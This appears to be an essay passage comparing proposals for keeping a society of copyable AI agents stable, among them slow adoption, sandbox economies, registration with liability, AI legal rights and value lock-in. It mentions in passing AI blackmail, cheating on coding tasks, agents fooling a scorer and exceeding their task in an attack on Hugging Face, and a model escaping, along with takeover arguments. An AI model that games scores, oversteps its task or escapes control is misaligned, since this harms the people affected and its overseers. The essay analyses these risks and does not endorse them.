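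One argument against demanding a description of a stable alternative is that nobody in 1800 could have described today's economy, with its software engineers, central banks and pensions. An economist who concluded from this that industry must end in collapse would have been wrong. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because British wages stagnated for decades during industrialisation and governments invented many of today's economic safeguards only after disasters. The United States, for example, introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed.

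An equilibrium may exist even if no one has managed to describe it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, if players can choose among their options at random. His proof doesn't show what the equilibrium looks like, and the equilibrium may be unstable or bad for everyone. The proof also requires a fixed list of players. Kulveit notes that models of competition usually assume that the players can be counted, which is hard when agents can copy themselves, split and merge.

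Those who predict a breakdown also need to give an account that can be tested. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have aims alien to ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett et al. argue that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, and none about earlier ones, is in practice impossible to test. They add that the book's real examples of bad behaviour, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, look human rather than alien.

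The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, have a commercial interest in whether AI agents would be destabilising. They doubt that upheaval must end in catastrophe, but not all of them expect a quiet future. Erdil and Besiroglu have argued that AI might cause explosive growth.

Barnett and colleagues argue that people make technologies safe by using them, noticing problems and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this must fail with superintelligence, because nobody would survive the first serious mistake. Barnett and colleagues reply that people can learn from AI systems' failures as the systems pass through the wide range between being powerless and being able to take over the world. Microsoft is in that range, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer anyone.

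The attack on Hugging Face, eight months later, gives each side some support. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI system games its score instead of doing the task, among the most plausible future risks. The agents in July were trying to fool a scorer, and OpenAI found and fixed weaknesses afterwards. But another model escaped in September. Fixes also have to keep pace with the agents. If the length of task agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, then by the time a fix that takes 3.6 months is ready, they can finish tasks twice as long as they could when the fault was exposed.

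Readers who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum object that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so the lack of evidence today proves little. One writes that it is silly to answer a logical argument about the future by asking for data. That is right if the argument states its premises, because critics can then check them, which they can't do with a story that leaves its premises unstated. For example, critics of Ely and Szentes's theorem about machines that over-copy can check whether real software inherits small faults as exactly as the model requires.

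Kulveit considers an economist's forecast that depends on ten assumptions, any of which could reverse the forecast if it were wrong. If each assumption has a 60% chance of being right, all ten are right in only 0.6% of cases. By the same calculation, a forecast of breakdown that needed ten such steps would be equally unlikely. The calculation understates the probability of both forecasts, because assumptions are often correlated and several routes can lead to the same result. The claim that nobody has shown society will break down doesn't require a description of a stable alternative. The claim that society will remain stable does, and the claim that it will break down requires a feedback loop with an estimated gain.

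### Four questions for each proposal

Some writers have tried, at least in part, to describe a stable alternative. The table compares seven proposals on the same questions. Where a proposal does not address a question directly, the entry is the answer it seems to imply.

| Proposal | What limits copying? | Who owns the output? | What happens to a rule-breaker? | What restores order after a shock? |
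|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Nothing directly, but firms take decades to make use of agents | Mostly today's owners | Ordinary law applies | People who still supervise the work |
| Separate markets for agents | All of a person's copies share one budget | The people the agents act for | It loses its credentials | Operators close the border to the human economy |
| Registration and liability | Data centres refuse unregistered agents | The registered owner | The owner pays and the agent loses its registration | Insurance pays and operators reverse transactions |
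| Economic rights for AIs | Only the cost of compute | AIs keep what they earn | Courts award damages and others stop trading with it | Both sides want to resume trade |
| Care by stronger agents | No answer | Probably the stronger agents | No answer | The goodwill of the stronger agents |
| Abundance and a right to leave | No answer | Many groups, each with a share | Its members leave and its neighbours defend themselves | Peace pays better than war |
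| Institutions fixed in place by AI | One dominant institution | Whoever that institution favours | Loyal agents find and stop it | Stored copies rebuild the institution |

### Slow adoption

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that they use "normal" to disagree with people who treat AI as something like a separate species, and stresses that the word does not mean mundane or predictable. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the effects of a capable system will take decades because there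 are so many bottlenecks in the way.

Stability depends a good deal on how quickly agents replace workers. Suppose agents could eventually do half of all jobs. If firms took thirty years to hand those jobs over, about 1.7% of jobs would go each year. With a working life of forty years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so firms could in principle shrink without dismissing anyone, although young people would find fewer openings. If firms took five years, 10% of jobs would go each year, four times as many as retirement could absorb.

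Narayanan has since said, in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. But he does not expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work suddenly. In a later note on Anthropic's figures for automated research, he predicts that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people places to intervene, and he wants regulators to focus on research loops that run without people.

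Few other proposals name a condition under which they would fail. It is unclear whether the world is approaching that condition. METR's review of Anthropic found a faster pace but not a closed loop. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the company was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A claim of accelerating progress may appeal to investors, but a company can be penalised for misleading them.

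*Iron Makes Iron* uses "weak recursion" for a technology that is a key input into making more of itself. It treats AI that controls the development of its successors as a separate, narrower risk, and Narayanan's condition concerns that narrower risk. AI could therefore speed up research considerably without proving him wrong, as long as people still made the important decisions.

Slow adoption doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual impact doesn't make a technology normal. This objection is strong where the danger is gradual, as with people's loss of political influence. A participant in the discussion *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* reads the normal-technology view as assuming that AI systems would be roughly as safe as people. Another describes chief executives who leave many of their decisions to AI. Such executives would still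 sign everything, but their signatures would be a weak check if they no longer understood what they were signing.

### Separate markets for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different way to limit disruption, in which people deliberately design the markets where AI agents trade with one another. They call these markets "sandbox economies" and ask how easily money and problems can spread from them into the human economy. They expect the two to become openly connected by default, because companies are linking agents to ordinary payment systems without any overall plan.

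One of their suggestions is to give each person's agents the same starting amount of a special currency, which they use to bid for scarce resources. This would remove much of the advantage of copying. Someone with 100 credits and 1,000 agents has a tenth of a credit per agent, and can't outbid a neighbour whose single agent has 100. The rule requires proof that each account belongs to a different person, since otherwise one person could open a thousand accounts.

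A border can also slow the spread of a crash from the agent economy to the human one. If agents lose a billion credits in a minute, but each credit is worth a dollar and people can exchange at most 10 million credits a day, panicking owners can sell only $10 million worth a day, which gives regulators time to act. But an agent that can spend only credits can't book a hotel, so owners and hotels will both want exceptions, and every exception makes the border easier to cross.

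The proposal also depends on agents staying inside the sandbox. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it had far more control over them than the operator of a public market would have. The proposal is most convincing for uses where agents have little to gain by leaving, such as dividing computing time within a university.

### Registration and liability

Governments could instead let agents into the ordinary economy but require each one to have an identity and an owner responsible for it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues describe systems that would link an agent's actions to its user, certify how it behaves, and let operators undo harmful actions. Company registers and number plates similarly help identify firms and drivers.

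Such a system could have helped Hugging Face in July, since the company disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. However, agents that break in with stolen credentials are unlikely to identify themselves. Registration would limit copying only if data centres refused to run unregistered agents, and even then it would not stop anyone who owned enough chips to run the agents themselves.

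Liability gives owners a reason to prevent damage, but only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs agents that have a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the firm can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend $50 million on removing the danger, although doing so would prevent $100 million of expected damage.

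Compulsory insurance could close the gap, because an insurer that had to cover the full damage would charge a careless firm more. But insurers depend on claims occurring independently. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% annual chance of causing $10 million of damage, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and pay them from $100 million in premiums. If all the firms run copies of one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. It would need very large reserves or a government guarantee. Insurers might therefore charge more for popular models, which would give firms a reason to choose less common ones.

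Of the proposals in the table, this one needs the fewest new institutions, and it doesn't depend on agents being weak. However, it addresses accidents and crimes but not wages or political influence, so even if every agent were properly registered, there could still be no need for human workers.

### Legal rights for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AIs with their own aims. If the law treats such an AI as property, people can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like. The AI then has little to lose by attacking first, and people who know this have a reason to attack before it does.

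Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then gain from many small trades, and would lose those gains by fighting. They compare this to the way trade promotes peace between countries. Their case rests on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs have feelings.

Suppose trade is worth 1 unit a year to each side, and a successful surprise attack is worth 5 units but ends the trade. Peace is the better choice for either side if it expects trade to last more than five years. But if people's work becomes less useful to AIs, and trade brings an AI only 0.1 units a year, peace is the better choice for the AI only if it expects trade to last more than fifty years.

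Copying could cause such a fall, because an AI that can cheaply start another copy of itself has little reason to pay a person for the same work. If future systems replace people as cheaply as present ones write dull advertising text, Kulveit thinks the value of human work might fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. Explaining a job to a person would then cost more than the work was worth. He compares human workers to five-year-olds, whom nobody employs even though they could do something useful. Trade might still be worthwhile if people owned land, electricity or chips, but peace would then depend more on their property than on their labour.

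A reader of the article asks whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The proposal has no built-in protection against this. An AI that keeps its earnings can spend them on more copies, which restores the loop in Karnofsky's Duplicator, with AIs instead of people as the owners. Taxes could slow this loop. The law would also have to decide what happens when an AI with $1 million makes 1,000 copies. The copies could split the money without changing the total, but votes and guaranteed incomes would be harder to divide because each copy could claim a full one.

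### Relations between unequals

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who spoke at the 2025 workshop, expects future beings to differ enormously in power and intelligence. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he suggested aiming for "healthy asymmetric" relationships, such as those between parents and children. Such relationships would not require people to match the capabilities of AI agents.

Kulveit uses the same comparison as a warning. A five-year-old has preferences, but parents can change many of them, sometimes just by explaining what will happen next. The law therefore protects children from some kinds of influence, even from their own parents. If people became as easy to influence as children, they might need similar protection, and economists could no longer assume that adults know what they want and pursue it. A state can take a child away from its parents, but Ngo's comparison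 leaves open who would do that for people.

Parents also usually love their children, whereas developers would have to produce such care in AI systems. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, suggested at the workshop filling the internet with high-quality examples of AI acting on good values, so that future models would learn from them. This would take few resources to try, but OpenAI's agents in July mostly recognised that they were exceeding their task and continued anyway, so knowing what good behaviour looks like may not be enough to ensure it.

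Stronger agents might also leave people alone without caring about them. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that relations between unequal species tend to settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference, none of which is catastrophic. But human history suggests that indifference is safe only for species that need nothing a stronger species wants. When people clear forests for farmland, for example, they harm the animals living there but rarely hate them.

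### Abundance and the right to leave

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects broader hopes. One is that great wealth will make conflict not worth the risk. Suppose two groups own 1,000 units each, and a war would leave the winner with 2,000 and the loser with 1. If a group values every doubling of its wealth equally, winning brings one doubling and losing brings about ten halvings, so it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 91%. If each group owned only 2 units, and a war would leave the winner with 4 and the loser with 1, a chance above 50% would be enough.

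The result changes for an agent that values every unit of resources equally, because it would attack at roughly even odds however rich both sides were. The survey lists among the assumptions behind hopes for a stable alternative that agents don't value resources this way and that nobody gets far enough ahead to impose their will. Carlsmith's replicators would violate the first assumption, and successful recursive self-improvement at one company might violate the second.

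Another hope is that many communities could live by different values as long as anyone dissatisfied could leave. This would protect people from a bad ruler without requiring agreement on what a good society looks like. But some authority would have to stop powerful communities from trapping their members, and nobody could be free to leave that authority. Competition between communities could also eliminate the less competitive ones even if everyone remained free to leave. In the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge asks how human values might survive among many competing AIs. Millidge notes that many animals share a good number of those values, which suggests that competition doesn't always eliminate them.

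### Institutions that never change

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most complete answers to the four questions. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is possible, and leave open whether anyone would want such an institution.

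Ordinary institutions don't last nearly that long. An institution with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and practically no chance of surviving a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to cut that annual risk to about one in 1.4 million.

Human institutions lose their purpose because people die, forget and come to want other things. An AI institution could store copies of its original values in many places and correct any errors in them. In a hard case, it could start a fresh AI that had not had the chance to drift, explain the facts to it and ask for a ruling. It could also ask many AIs with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. If each of eleven AIs had an independent 10% chance of ruling wrongly, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. If they all shared a fault that misled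 them in the same 10% of cases, voting would not make errors any rarer.

Finnveden and his co-authors assume that this institution has no serious military or economic rival, for instance because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. Its loyal AIs would outnumber everyone else and could watch them closely enough to stop any rival from emerging. Copying makes the arrangement so stable because the institution controls by far the most copies.

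Developers would first have to learn to give AI systems exactly the values they intend, and Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody yet knows how. Success is the greater worry, because it could make bad values permanent. If the leading powers of 1800 had been able to fix their values in place, they might have preserved slavery forever. A very cautious institution might even ban philosophy to prevent arguments from changing people's minds.

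Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open by delaying events that would commit civilisation to one path and preventing autocracy after AGI. The survey of positive visions describes similar plans for an intermediate state in which people keep reflecting before deciding anything permanent. Such a state needs protection from anyone who wants to decide sooner, and the institution protecting it might not want to give up its power.

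### Assumptions about capability and copying

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to assuming away the capability in dispute. Their human bottleneck consists of work that agents can't do or that people refuse to hand over. That may be accurate for the next decade, but it doesn't describe a world where agents match skilled people at everything. In one of the scenarios that Beatrice Erkers presented at the 2025 workshop, governments and companies cooperate to limit AGI that acts on its own and develop AI as a tool instead. This could be good policy, but it removes the agents, so it doesn't describe how a society with them could be stable.

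Proposals for separate markets and registration allow for capable agents but assume that somebody can enforce limits on copying. They would be much more credible if the supply of advanced chips stayed concentrated, and much less credible if agents could run on ordinary laptops. Salib, Goldstein and Ngo accept both the capability and the copying, so they have to rely on people having something to trade or on the goodwill of stronger agents. *AGI and Lock-in* also accepts both, but assumes that one side has already won.

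The survey finds that positive visions tend to describe an end state but not how to reach it. For example, a universal income of $1,000 a month for everyone in the world would cost about $96 trillion a year, most of the world's present output. If agents raised output tenfold, it would cost less than a tenth of output. The world might then afford it easily, but people who lost their wages before output grew that much would need the money sooner.
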